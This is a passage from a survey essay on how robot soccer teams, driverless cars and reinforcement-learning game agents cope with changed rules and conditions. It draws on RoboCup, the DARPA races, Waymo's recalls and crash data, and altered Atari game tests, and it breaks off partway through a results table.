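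By 2011 only the colours of the goals distinguished one end of the field from the other, and for 2012 the league made both goals yellow. *Autonomous Multi-Robot Soccer* (Kent, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2012) describes how this affected a student team at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, which was halfway through its project. A robot could still work out where it stood relative to a goal, but no longer whether to attack or defend it. The students had to rework their localization program to identify a goal by the team of the goalkeeper in front of it. They judged this good enough to stop the robots from scoring own goals, although it works only when a goalkeeper is there.

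Other teams used cues from beyond the field. UNSW Australia, which won the title in 2014 and 2015, used the surroundings as a visual compass. To keep teams from exploiting such cues, the RoboCup Technical Committee's *RoboCup Standard Platform League (NAO) Rule Book* (2016) allowed the head referee to move objects around the field, or send people to stand elsewhere, before or during a game. If a team hung a bright banner behind one goal to help its robots orient themselves, the referee could take it down.

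White goals replaced the yellow ones in 2015. In 2016 the league introduced a black and white ball and let teams wear jerseys of almost any colour. Eight teams also played in a new Outdoor Competition that year, held in a glass pavilion. They played on artificial grass instead of carpet, in daylight and the shadows of the building's frame.

### B-Human in 2016

B-Human, a joint team of the University of Bremen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), had won four titles by then. *B-Human 2016* (Röfer, Laue and Richter-Klug, 2016) reports that the changes made many established methods useless. Programs could no longer find the ball by searching for an orange spot, or the goals by searching for a yellow rectangle. The lines, the goals and most of the ball were now white, and the NAOs also have round white plastic parts.

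The team first changed how its program handled colour. The new version classifies a pixel as field if its colour is saturated and greenish, and as black or white, depending on its brightness, if the colour is unsaturated. Saturation and hue vary less with the lighting than raw camera values do. Classifying an image from the upper camera takes 4 of the roughly 17 milliseconds available per image at 60 images a second.

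The new ball detector works in four steps:

1. The program scans the image along vertical lines for gaps in the green that are large enough for a ball and contain enough white. It drops candidates that lie well inside a detected robot or too close to another candidate.
2. Around each remaining candidate, it computes a contrast image, in which outlines stand out, and searches for the outline of a ball. The position and tilt of the camera determine how large a ball should look at that spot.
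3. It scores how well the outline fits. The less green there is around a candidate, the higher the score it needs, since it may be part of a robot. A candidate with green on all sides and a high score counts as the ball immediately.
4. For the others, the program samples the brightness at fixed points on the supposed ball, corrects for the shadow on the lower half, and sorts the points into black and white. It then looks up the result in a table of every pattern that the official ball can show, whichever way it has rolled.

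The detector found balls up to five metres away with only a few false detections. The ball no longer had to be orange, but it still needed the official diameter and print. A ball with stars instead of patches would fail the fourth step and be accepted only when it lay alone on the green. The detector also still depended on lighting. On one dark indoor field, the team had to accept lower detection scores to find the ball at all, and the program then mistook other robots' feet for balls more often.

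These errors forced a change in the ball tracker, the program that estimates the ball's position and speed. With the orange ball, most games had passed without a single false detection, so the tracker could react to every sighting. The new detector made several mistakes per game, any of which could send a robot after a ball that did not exist. The tracker now waits for several sightings close together in space and time. This makes it react slightly later, but Röfer and colleagues found it still fast enough for blocking shots. Waiting removes isolated errors but may not remove repeated ones, such as when a foot looks like a ball in several images in a row. The tracker therefore also ignores balls that appear where a teammate has reported standing, but it can't do the same for opponents because it doesn't receive their position reports.

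Localization changed as well. B-Human's robots had relied mainly on the yellow goalposts, which were nearly the only landmarks from which a lost robot could recover its position. The team wrote a detector for the white goals of 2015, but it took too much computing time and, in some halls, needed a lot of calibration to distinguish the white posts from the background. In 2016 the robots ignored the goals and used combinations of field lines instead. For example, a robot can calculate its position and heading from the centre circle and the halfway line. Lines are visible from most of the field and always have green carpet around them. In the second half of the indoor final, one robot detected such a combination every 668 milliseconds on average and never went more than nine seconds without one.

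A robot gets a penalty for leaving the field, which it usually does because it has lost track of its position or is chasing something it has mistaken for the ball. At RoboCup 2016, the average team received 35.45 of these penalties, or 5.8 per game. The team B-Human received two in eleven games and traced both to human error. The year before, under easier rules, it had received 15 in seven games. The improvement came partly from hardware, since more of the team's robots now had a gyroscope that measures turning.

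B-Human won the indoor title. In the Outdoor Competition it scored 18 goals, one more than its seven rivals combined, but lost the final. Röfer and colleagues blame the walk, which was not robust enough for artificial grass. The robots moved slowly and fell often. Their cameras benefited from the good light in the pavilion, but the falls and the slow walk kept the robots further from the ball, where it was harder to see. The team had prepared better for a change in what the robots sensed than for a change in the physics. The next year the league made artificial turf its standard surface.

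### Rules as evidence

Since 2012 the two halves of the field have looked the same from opposite directions. Let $x$ be a robot's true position and heading and $x'$ the same pose rotated by half a turn about the centre of the field. Every line and goalpost looks the same from both, so $p(o \mid x, m) = p(o \mid x', m)$ for any observation $o$ of the field, and Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{p(x \mid o)}{p(x' \mid o)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(x')}.$$

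Seeing more lines does not help the robot, because it leaves the relative odds of the two poses unchanged, so B-Human uses the rules to tell them apart.

B-Human's *Self-Localization*, part of the team's software documentation, describes a particle filter with only 12 particles, each of which refines its own estimate. Sometimes a combination of lines yields two possible poses. At kick-off, and when a robot returns from a penalty, the rules place every robot in its own half (or in the centre circle), so the program picks the pose there. At other times it picks the pose more compatible with its previous estimate, on the assumption that "no teleportation happens in real games." The museum robots' kidnapping test would violate that assumption.

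Replacing the current penalty rule with an earlier one shows how much depends on it. Under the 2012 rules, as Kent and colleagues summarise them, a robot came back from a penalty in the half farther from the ball. Suppose B-Human's current program had to play by that rule on a field 9 metres long and 6 metres wide. Positions are in metres from the centre, and the first number increases towards the opponents' goal. The ball is in the robot's own half, at $(-2, 0)$, so the referee puts the robot in the opponents' half, on the left touchline at $(3.2, 3)$, facing the field.

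The robot sees the lines and calculates two poses, the true one and its mirror image at $(-3.2, -3)$, on the right touchline of its own half. The program picks the mirror image. When the robot then sees the ball, it estimates the ball's position as $(2, 0)$, within reach of the opponents' goal. It walks up to the ball and kicks it towards its own goal. The robot can't detect the mistake from the field lines, because they all appear where the map predicts. The second assumption then preserves the error, since each new pair of poses includes one that agrees with the wrong estimate.

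The programmers could not fix this just by swapping one half for the other. To determine which half it was in, the robot would first need to get the ball's position from a teammate.

Older versions of the program had a safeguard for robots that had confused the two ends of the field. If several teammates reported the ball at the mirror image of where a robot saw it, the program flipped that robot's estimate of its position. B-Human deleted this code for 2023 because false sightings had sometimes flipped a correct estimate, and no robot had needed the correction in the whole 2019 tournament. The league had also cut the number of messages robots could send, to encourage smarter communication, so robots received far fewer of the ball reports that the safeguard had relied on.

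### Adaptation by engineers and by robots

Between the tournaments of 2015 and 2016, B-Human's robots did not discover that the ball had changed. The rules announced it, and people rewrote the software. Write $\pi_{15}$ and $\pi_{16}$ for a team's programs in the two years, and $c_{15}$ and $c_{16}$ for the conditions. The change in performance from one tournament to the next is

$$J(\pi_{16}, c_{16}) - J(\pi_{15}, c_{15}) = \big[J(\pi_{16}, c_{16}) - J(\pi_{15}, c_{16})\big] - \big[J(\pi_{15}, c_{15}) - J(\pi_{15}, c_{16})\big].$$

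The first bracket is how much the engineers' work improved performance under the new conditions. The second is the old program's performance gap, the loss caused by the rule change. A tournament shows only the difference between the two, because no team enters last year's software. B-Human's penalties for leaving the field fell although the game had become harder, so the engineers' improvements more than made up for any loss from the new rules. For the ball detector, the second bracket is clear without an experiment, because a program that looks for orange will not find a black and white ball.

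Match results also only compare teams with each other, so somebody still wins if a change halves every team's performance. According to RoboCup's hall of fame, B-Human won 12 of the league's titles between 2009 and 2025, under many versions of the rules. That is good evidence that the team can rebuild its software quickly, but little evidence that any one version of the software was robust. The software could even change within a match, since the 2016 rules let teams change their programs during the ten-minute half-time break.

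One RoboCup event, the Drop-in Player Competition, did isolate adaptation by the robots. Each team contributed one robot to sides that the organisers drew at random. Once the organisers had announced a line-up, nobody could change the code to tell a robot anything about its teammates or opponents. Robots scored points for results and for teamwork, which human judges assessed on passing, positioning and whether a robot took the ball from its own teammates. A robot with routines designed for four copies of itself would have had trouble here. However, the competition tested adaptation only to unfamiliar players, because the ball and the field were as the engineers expected.

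The league has also tried to reduce tuning by hand. The RoboCup Technical Committee's *RoboCup Standard Platform League (NAO) Rule Book* (2024), a draft for 2025, recommends placing fields near windows where possible and sets a minimum of 300 lux for most of the field. Before a game, somebody can press two buttons on a robot to put it into a state in which it calibrates itself. A referee sends the robots to their kick-off positions by raising both arms after a random delay of 10 to 120 seconds, so a program cannot simply learn when to expect the signal.

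### Software for playing anywhere

A few researchers have tried to build robots that work out what kind of game they are in. In *Play Everywhere*, Suriani, Musumeci and colleagues (2024) compare this to people moving from a proper pitch to a street. Their NAO robot looks for a ball, goalposts, players and field lines, and chooses its aim based on what it finds. If it sees only a ball, it walks to the ball. If it also sees goalposts, it tries to score. If it sees a complete field, it assumes there are opponents and protects the ball as well.

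The program writes these aims in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

$$\begin{aligned}
G_0 &= O(\text{at ball}),\\
G_1 &= G_0 \wedge O(\text{goal scored}),\\
G_2 &= G_1 \wedge (\text{ball safe}\; S\; \text{at ball}).
\end{aligned}$$

$O$ means that something has been true at least once, and $A\,S\,B$ means that $A$ has held since $B$ happened. A planning program turns the chosen aim into a policy that covers the different ways an action might turn out. A new rule becomes another clause in the aim, and the description of the robot's actions can stay the same. A separate layer of the program links everyday objects to their roles in soccer, so two soda cans can serve as goalposts.

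The robot adapts in the sense that nobody has to tell it which game to play. But it picks from a list that the engineers drew up, and it recognises soda cans because they built a detector for them. It would not recognise two shoes on the grass, so it would walk to the ball and stop. On a marked field without opponents, it would play more cautiously than necessary. Suriani and colleagues demonstrate the three cases but give no success rates, so it is unclear how often the robot identifies the game correctly. They also do not compare it with a conventional program.

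### RoboCup 2026: new robots, larger teams

In 2026 the Standard Platform League merged with the Humanoid League, where teams had traditionally built their own robots. The new Humanoid Soccer League has three divisions, and Robohub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) counted 18 teams in the small division, 16 in the middle and 22 in the large. Teams could build a humanoid, buy one, or borrow one made by the company Booster from the shared pool that RoboCup's *Call for Participation* had promised. Many teams didn't design their own robots, so software was again the main difference between them.

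The 2026 RoboCup tournament in Incheon, South Korea, began with two setup days. In *Final Newsletter before the Competition* (2026), the organisers promised to have borrowed robots ready at least 30 minutes before a game, which leaves little time to adapt to an unfamiliar one. The University of Texas at Austin team had tested mostly with its own two robots and had to borrow a third to field a full side. Irving reports in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (2026) that the borrowed robot had different cameras and firmware. The field was also larger and more open than the one at home, which exposed weaknesses in localization and made it harder to search for the ball. The team spent much of the first two days adapting its software.

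Some faults appeared only during matches. When the team had an indirect free kick, its robot repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate even if there was none on the field, because the programmers had assumed one would be there. They concluded that more testing in simulation would have saved them time. Texas lost its first match 1–0, then won four and drew one in the rest of the group stage, and finished fourth of 22. Irving writes that the robots adapted to opponents in real time during games. However, people had to adapt the robots to the new cameras and the larger field.

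B-Human switched to the Booster K1 and won another title. *Change Log 2026* (2026) describes the many changes its engineers made. They trained a new neural network to detect balls and robots, and replaced the programs for walking, kicking and standing up with policies from reinforcement learning. The team's whistle detector had been trained on sound recorded at 22 kilohertz, but the K1's microphones record at 16, so the software now converts the sound before the detector receives it. A robot that takes a free kick must not touch the ball twice in a row, so the program adds a large time penalty to the kicker for a few seconds when deciding which robot should go to the ball next, and another robot takes over.

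On 5 July 2026, B-Human beat HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4–0. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids. Wheeled robots in the small-size league had played eleven a side about a decade earlier. The humanoid match was an exhibition on a field scaled to robots 95 centimetres tall, according to Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026). Most of that year's regular games had three robots a side and some had five, and B-Human had used one strategy for both. Eleven a side needed a separate strategy and a new algorithm for assigning players to positions, because the old one was too slow to place ten field players during play. There are 24 ways to assign four players to four positions and 3,628,800 ways to assign ten to ten.

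## Driverless cars on desert courses and city streets, 2004 to 2026

RoboCup teams learn of rule changes before a tournament and can rewrite their software in time. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave teams in its 2004 and 2005 desert races the route only two hours before the start, and nobody could help a car once it had set off.

### Across the Mojave

On 13 March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles started on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and none covered more than 5% of it. On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles tried a new course and five finished. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the winner, a Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford team had fitted with sensors and computers. The car finished in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes.

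Before both races, DARPA announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the whole course. The terrain was therefore not the main obstacle in 2004, and the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem.

The organisers had also removed much of the difficulty. They supplied the route as a list of 2,935 waypoints, with a speed limit and a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide for each stretch, so no car had to choose between roads. There was no traffic, and when one car caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one could pass it as a stationary obstacle. The cars still had to find the drivable surface inside the corridor and avoid rocks, posts and ditches at speed.

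Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof that scanned the ground up to 25 metres ahead. The simplest version of its software marked a spot as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. But a car pitches and rolls on a rough track. At 25 metres, a half-degree error in the estimated tilt shifts a point by about 22 centimetres, so flat ground scanned twice can look like a step. On recordings of ground known to be drivable, this rule marked 12.6% of the area as obstacles, and some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

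The team noticed that the error grew with the time between the two scans, because the tilt estimate drifts. They treated the error in the height difference between points measured at times $k$ and $m$ as normally distributed, with

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z_k - Z_m) \propto |k - m|.$$

The program then marked an obstacle only if drift was unlikely to explain the difference. To set the thresholds, the team had a person drive over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, then adjusted its parameters to fit these labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of ground beside the road marked as obstacles fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the program was still reporting obstacles.

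This remedy depended on accurate time stamps. During the race the laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time, and the readings got the wrong stamps. Phantom obstacles reappeared, and in four cases Stanley swerved sharply, once on an open lake bed with nothing to avoid.

### A colour model that kept retraining

The lasers detected obstacles reliably out to about 22 metres, which was enough at 25 miles an hour, but the team estimated that the car would need to reach 35. A camera could show the road 70 metres ahead. However, the colour of a desert road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so a fixed colour table like those the early RoboCup teams used would soon have been wrong.

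Stanley's program therefore relearned the colour of the road as the car drove. The lasers first found a patch of drivable ground 10 to 20 metres ahead. The program used the patch's pixels in the camera image as examples of drivable ground. It grouped these pixels into a few clusters of similar colours and compared them with the clusters in its memory. If a new cluster was close to an old one, the program merged them. Otherwise it stored the new one and, if the memory was full, deleted the cluster based on the fewest pixels. It then searched the rest of the image for pixels that matched a stored colour and connected to the patch. Merging let the program follow gradual changes in the light, and new clusters let it adjust from pavement to grass in less than a second.

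Nobody had to label these images because the lasers measure shape and could label the ground correctly whatever its colour. The method assumes that the road further ahead has a colour the car has recently driven on. In tests on the 2004 course, it recognised 90% of the drivable surface on flat roads at 10 to 20 metres and 69% beyond 50 metres. On mountain roads, the figures were 88% and 55%. When the car was on pavement, the method classified drivable grass as off-limits until the car drove onto the grass.

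The team therefore let the camera influence only the speed. If the program found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour, which was slow enough to rely on the lasers alone. A mistake about colour would then delay the car rather than cause a collision. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to a car from Carnegie Mellon University.

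Stanley also adjusted its speed to the ground. It could not see ruts in advance, so it slowed down after a hard jolt and sped up again gradually, on the assumption that ruts come in groups. The team used a recording of a human driver to set how large a jolt was acceptable and how quickly the car regained speed. Rough or steep ground slowed the car on 18% of the course.

The supplied route was only roughly right. At Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest stretch, a bank of earth reached well into the official corridor. Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre there, and the team suspects that following the centre line would have ended its run in many places. Stanley got through because its software treated the waypoints as a rough guide and used the lasers to find the road's exact position. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley still couldn't distinguish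 tall grass from rocks or drive in traffic.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

DARPA's Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007 added traffic. Eleven driverless cars shared the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, with one another and with cars driven by people. Teams received a file a day in advance with the positions of the roads, lanes, intersections and parking spaces. A DARPA driver in a chase car followed each robot and could pause it by radio.

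About four and a half hours into the race, Talos, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collided at low speed with Cornell University's Skynet. Both went on to finish. The two teams pooled their logs, and Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, reconstruct the events from inside each car:

1. Skynet began to turn onto the main circuit. Its software had drawn the lane by joining the supplied waypoints with straight lines, which at this sharp bend cut off much of the real lane. Concrete barriers took up a good part of what was left. Slight variations in the laser readings were enough to make every path seem blocked, so Skynet repeatedly braked.
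2. The software then assigned some readings to the wrong object and created a phantom obstacle, which lasted about two seconds. It concluded that the lane was blocked, and Skynet reversed by about a car's length.
3. Talos came up behind Skynet's chase car. Because of a programming error, its map showed the lane as 3 metres too wide on the left, so Talos drove around the chase car when it should have queued.
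4. At the stop line, Talos detected no moving vehicles. Skynet was standing still, and Talos's software registered it as a cluster of static objects. It planned a path round Skynet's left side and then back to the right into the exit lane.
5. Skynet's readings shifted again, a path appeared to be open, and it moved forward. Its planner ignored Talos, which was outside the lane it had drawn.
6. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres a second. Talos's software treated an object as moving only above 3 metres a second, so it did not predict that Skynet would cross its path. It ran out of safe paths about half a second before the impact, too late to stop.

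If Skynet had pulled away faster, Talos would have classified it as a moving vehicle and given way. The MIT team had set the speed threshold high because a lower one would have filled the map with imaginary vehicles. When a car drives past a gap between two objects, the bit of wall visible through the gap seems to move. The team had earlier tried to recognise vehicles by their size and position in the lane, but gave this up after the program briefly lost track of a waiting car at an intersection, found it again, and treated it as a new arrival that had to wait for Talos.

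Fletcher and colleagues conclude that, apart from the lane-width error, the causes were difficult trade-offs and not just bugs. One of them was a clear case of brittleness. Talos cut in close to Skynet because its team had tuned it to get into its lane quickly, which had been necessary in a qualifying test with heavy oncoming traffic. Talos still had this tuning on the main circuit, which was one-way and so had no oncoming traffic.

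Human drivers at the event treated the robots differently. Earlier in the race, Skynet had stopped in the wrong lane, and a chase-car driver who had to get past drove onto the kerb to stay out of its way, although the robot in front had already shown that there was room on the road. The drivers of the traffic cars could not make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels for signs of what it would do next. They saw a car stopped in an intersection as one that might start moving, a category that Talos did not have.

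### Detailed maps in robotaxis

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, carry far more detailed maps than DARPA's road file. Before Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, which began as a Google project, opens a service area, it surveys the streets and builds a three-dimensional map showing lane edges, kerbs, stop lines, crossings and traffic lights. A car compares its laser scans with this map to find its position to within centimetres. The software can then look up which lane the car is in, where that lane leads and which signal controls it, and use the sensors mainly to detect what the map leaves out, such as people and other vehicles.

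This is a version of the static-world assumption used in the museum robots, but roadworks break it differently. If a crew closes a freeway lane with cones, the surrounding barriers, bridges and signs remain, so the car can still locate itself very accurately. However, its map now wrongly shows the lane as open. To stay out of the lane, the software has to recognise the cones as a closure and give them priority over the map.

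A car without a detailed map can still rely on outdated information, because the painted lines remain after a road crew closes a lane. A program that follows those lines must also be able to follow a row of cones instead when the two conflict.

The main argument for keeping maps is that they cover what the sensors can't see, such as a stop line behind a lorry or a lane that ends beyond a hill. A mismatch between map and sensors can also show that something has changed. Fletcher and colleagues wanted maps to include more information, such as whether a car can drive on the shoulder and how close the oncoming traffic is. With that information, Talos could have given less weight to staying in its lane and more to its distance from Skynet. They also recognized the difficulty of making map data accurate enough for decisions on which lives depend.

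The DARPA cars depended on their supplied route data to different degrees. Skynet took its lane directly from the waypoints and got stuck where they fitted the road badly. Talos shifted the supplied lanes to match the paint and kerbs it detected. This helps only where there is something to detect, and the intersection had no lane markings. Stanley used the supplied corridor as an outer limit and found the road inside it with its own sensors. This worked well in an empty desert, where the only rule was to stay in the corridor. In a city, a car also needs information about traffic rules, such as which lanes are for left turns only.

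Among today's companies, Tesla depends least on surveyed maps. Its cars use cameras, neural networks and an ordinary navigation map, which saves the cost of surveying and lets the same software run on roads that nobody has mapped in detail. It is hard to tell from crash records whether Tesla's cars cope better with changed roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its mileage.

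### Closed lanes and hand signals in 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and seven entered lanes under construction near San Francisco. The company suspended freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to update their software. According to the federal recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards."

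The second cause is almost the reverse of the failure in Victorville. Talos put staying in its lane ahead of keeping its distance, and Fletcher and colleagues recommended relaxing lane limits in an emergency. A Waymo car that enters a closed lane to get away from merging traffic has relaxed them too far. The right priority depends on the situation, because entering a closed lane with workers in it can be more dangerous than the traffic the car is avoiding.

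Freeway rides resumed from 29 July, starting in Phoenix. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo replied that there had been no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

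On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The first concerned eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes since the start of October. Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The second recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. A human driver would assume the order still applied. In the notation of the first section, the instruction was in the history $h_t$ but no longer in the observation $o_t$, and the software evidently gave it too little weight once the officer was out of view. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed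 freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November.

An update does not always fix the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. Federal investigators reopened the case in November 2026 after many more violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times. A May 2026 recall had a different cause. In San Antonio, an empty car drove onto a flooded road and the water carried it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

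### The crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
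| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human injury rate is corrected upward because drivers do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference 74%. The airbag figures show an 82% reduction with no such correction, so the result does not depend on it. The company also weighted the human rates by neighbourhood because its cars do much of their driving in dense districts where crashes are more common.

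The independent IIHS study produced similar results for an earlier period. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the institute considered the sample too small to be reliable.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Two pieces of evidence count against this. Waymo cites an insurance study, from a series it worked on with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims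 and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. And emergency braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes, whereas Waymo's largest advantage is at intersections, where it had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles. Its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, though these include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, makes a different objection in Infobae. Without disputing the average, he argues that company dashboards of overall results can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

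### How both can be true

The first explanation is that the two sets of facts barely overlap. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company considers its freeway mileage too small for statistics, while California's ban applies only to freeways. The comparison also counts crashes, and none of the eleven closed-lane incidents was a crash. If a car drives at speed past a road crew and hits nobody, its miles lower the crash rate wherever they are included.

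But even complete statistics could hide a serious weakness. Let $q$ be the share of miles driven in some rare kind of situation, $r_1$ the crash rate there and $r_0$ the rate everywhere else. The average is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 10,000 is of the rare kind, and that on those miles a robotaxi causes 100 times as many injury crashes as the average human driver, or 377 per million miles. If its rate on ordinary miles is 0.63, its overall rate is 0.67, the figure Waymo published. The rare miles would have to be more than 8,000 times as dangerous as average human driving to raise the robotaxi's overall rate to the human average.

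Such a fleet would still spare many people from injury, as long as the mix of miles stayed the same. If the company expanded into places where the rare situation came up on one mile in 100, the average would rise to 4.4, worse than the human 3.77, even with the same software. The published rate is good evidence about the streets and conditions in which Waymo has been driving, but much weaker evidence about new ones, such as freeways or snow. Waymo says its current cities get hardly any snow.

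Rare failures in a fleet also tend to repeat, because all the cars run nearly the same software. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes an example from Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle when a Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo made the same mistake with the same pickup. Two human drivers might both have misjudged it, but the first driver's error would have been a poor guide to what the second would do. Shared software also meant that the company could correct the fault in every car within weeks.

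### Remote helpers and service limits

Waymo's crash rate reflects help from people as well as the car's software. When a car meets something unusual, it can contact a person at a remote centre, who gives it more information about the scene. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. This help depends on the software detecting that it is in difficulty, an ability McCarthy found missing in expert systems. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that error will not prompt a call. Run-time alarms for learned policies are an attempt to detect such errors.

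Waymo also restricts where and when its cars drive. Engineers call the approved set of roads, weather and other conditions the operational design domain. In the terms of the first section, this restriction brings $D_{\text{use}}$ closer to $D_{\text{design}}$ without improving the controller. In May 2026 Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooded streets, as SFist (2026) reported. The suspension was sensible, but it affects the comparison with human drivers, because the human rates are based on annual mileage that includes driving through storms, while the robotaxis' mileage leaves out some of the worst weather.

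Restricting where a driverless car may go can also cause problems. One night in April 2024, a Waymo car returning to its San Francisco depot came to a closed road beside a freeway ramp. The only other route was the freeway, where Waymo did not yet allow its cars to go without a human driver. The car pulled over inside the coned-off area, and other vehicles followed it in, some with human drivers. Six Waymos got stuck there, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). A passer-by said people got out to move the cones and a construction sign so that traffic could get through. Waymo sent a roadside crew, which cleared the lanes within half an hour.

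## Altered game rules, learning agents and people, 2015 to 2026

The clearest evidence on rule changes comes from software agents in video games, where an experimenter can change one rule, keep everything else the same and repeat the test thousands of times. When a road crew closes a freeway lane, the rules change for a driverless car, but so do the scene and the traffic, so it is hard to tell which change caused an error.

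Many robots also learn from images by reinforcement learning, so they can pick up shortcuts in the same way as the game agents. But the size of the agents' losses does not carry over to robots, because most of the agents practised on a single game that hardly varied, whereas engineers often vary a robot's training on purpose. Games also have clean images and the same physics in every run, and in some tests the game waits while the program computes. A robot can work out a new rule correctly and still fail to carry out the physical movement.

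### From fixed games to altered ones

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen images and the score. For each possible action $a$, the network estimates $Q(o_t, a)$, the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

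$$R_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(o_{t+1}, a),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This procedure corrects wrong predictions of the score. If some cue on the screen always moves with the ball, the network can base its estimates on the cue and still predict the score correctly, so training leaves the habit in place.

By 2020, programs had beaten professional game testers at every game in the standard Atari benchmark. But researchers had almost always tested each program on the game it had trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes the exceptions. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of Atari games, and Farebrother and colleagues moved trained DQN agents to more complex versions of their games, where the agents did badly without further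 training. These tests share a weakness, because a change can make a game harder, and a lower score may then reflect only the added difficulty.

The game CoinRun gave clearer evidence of a shortcut. During training, the coin was at the end of the level, and agents learned to run to the end. When di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end.

### Easier games, lower scores

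Delfosse and colleagues avoided the problem of difficulty by making most of their altered games easier. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. In the road-crossing game Freeway, it can stop all the cars. HackAtari includes more than 224 variations of 33 games.

The team tested six algorithms that learn from screen images. Four were DQN and its relatives MDQN, C51 and i-DQN. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, train a policy directly, and IMPALA also used a more complex network. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of one original game, about 920 hours of play, and then played the altered game without further training.

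They also recruited people online, most of them not expert players, and analysed the results of 128. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. This covered 15 games with one change each. Some of the average scores were:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
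| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
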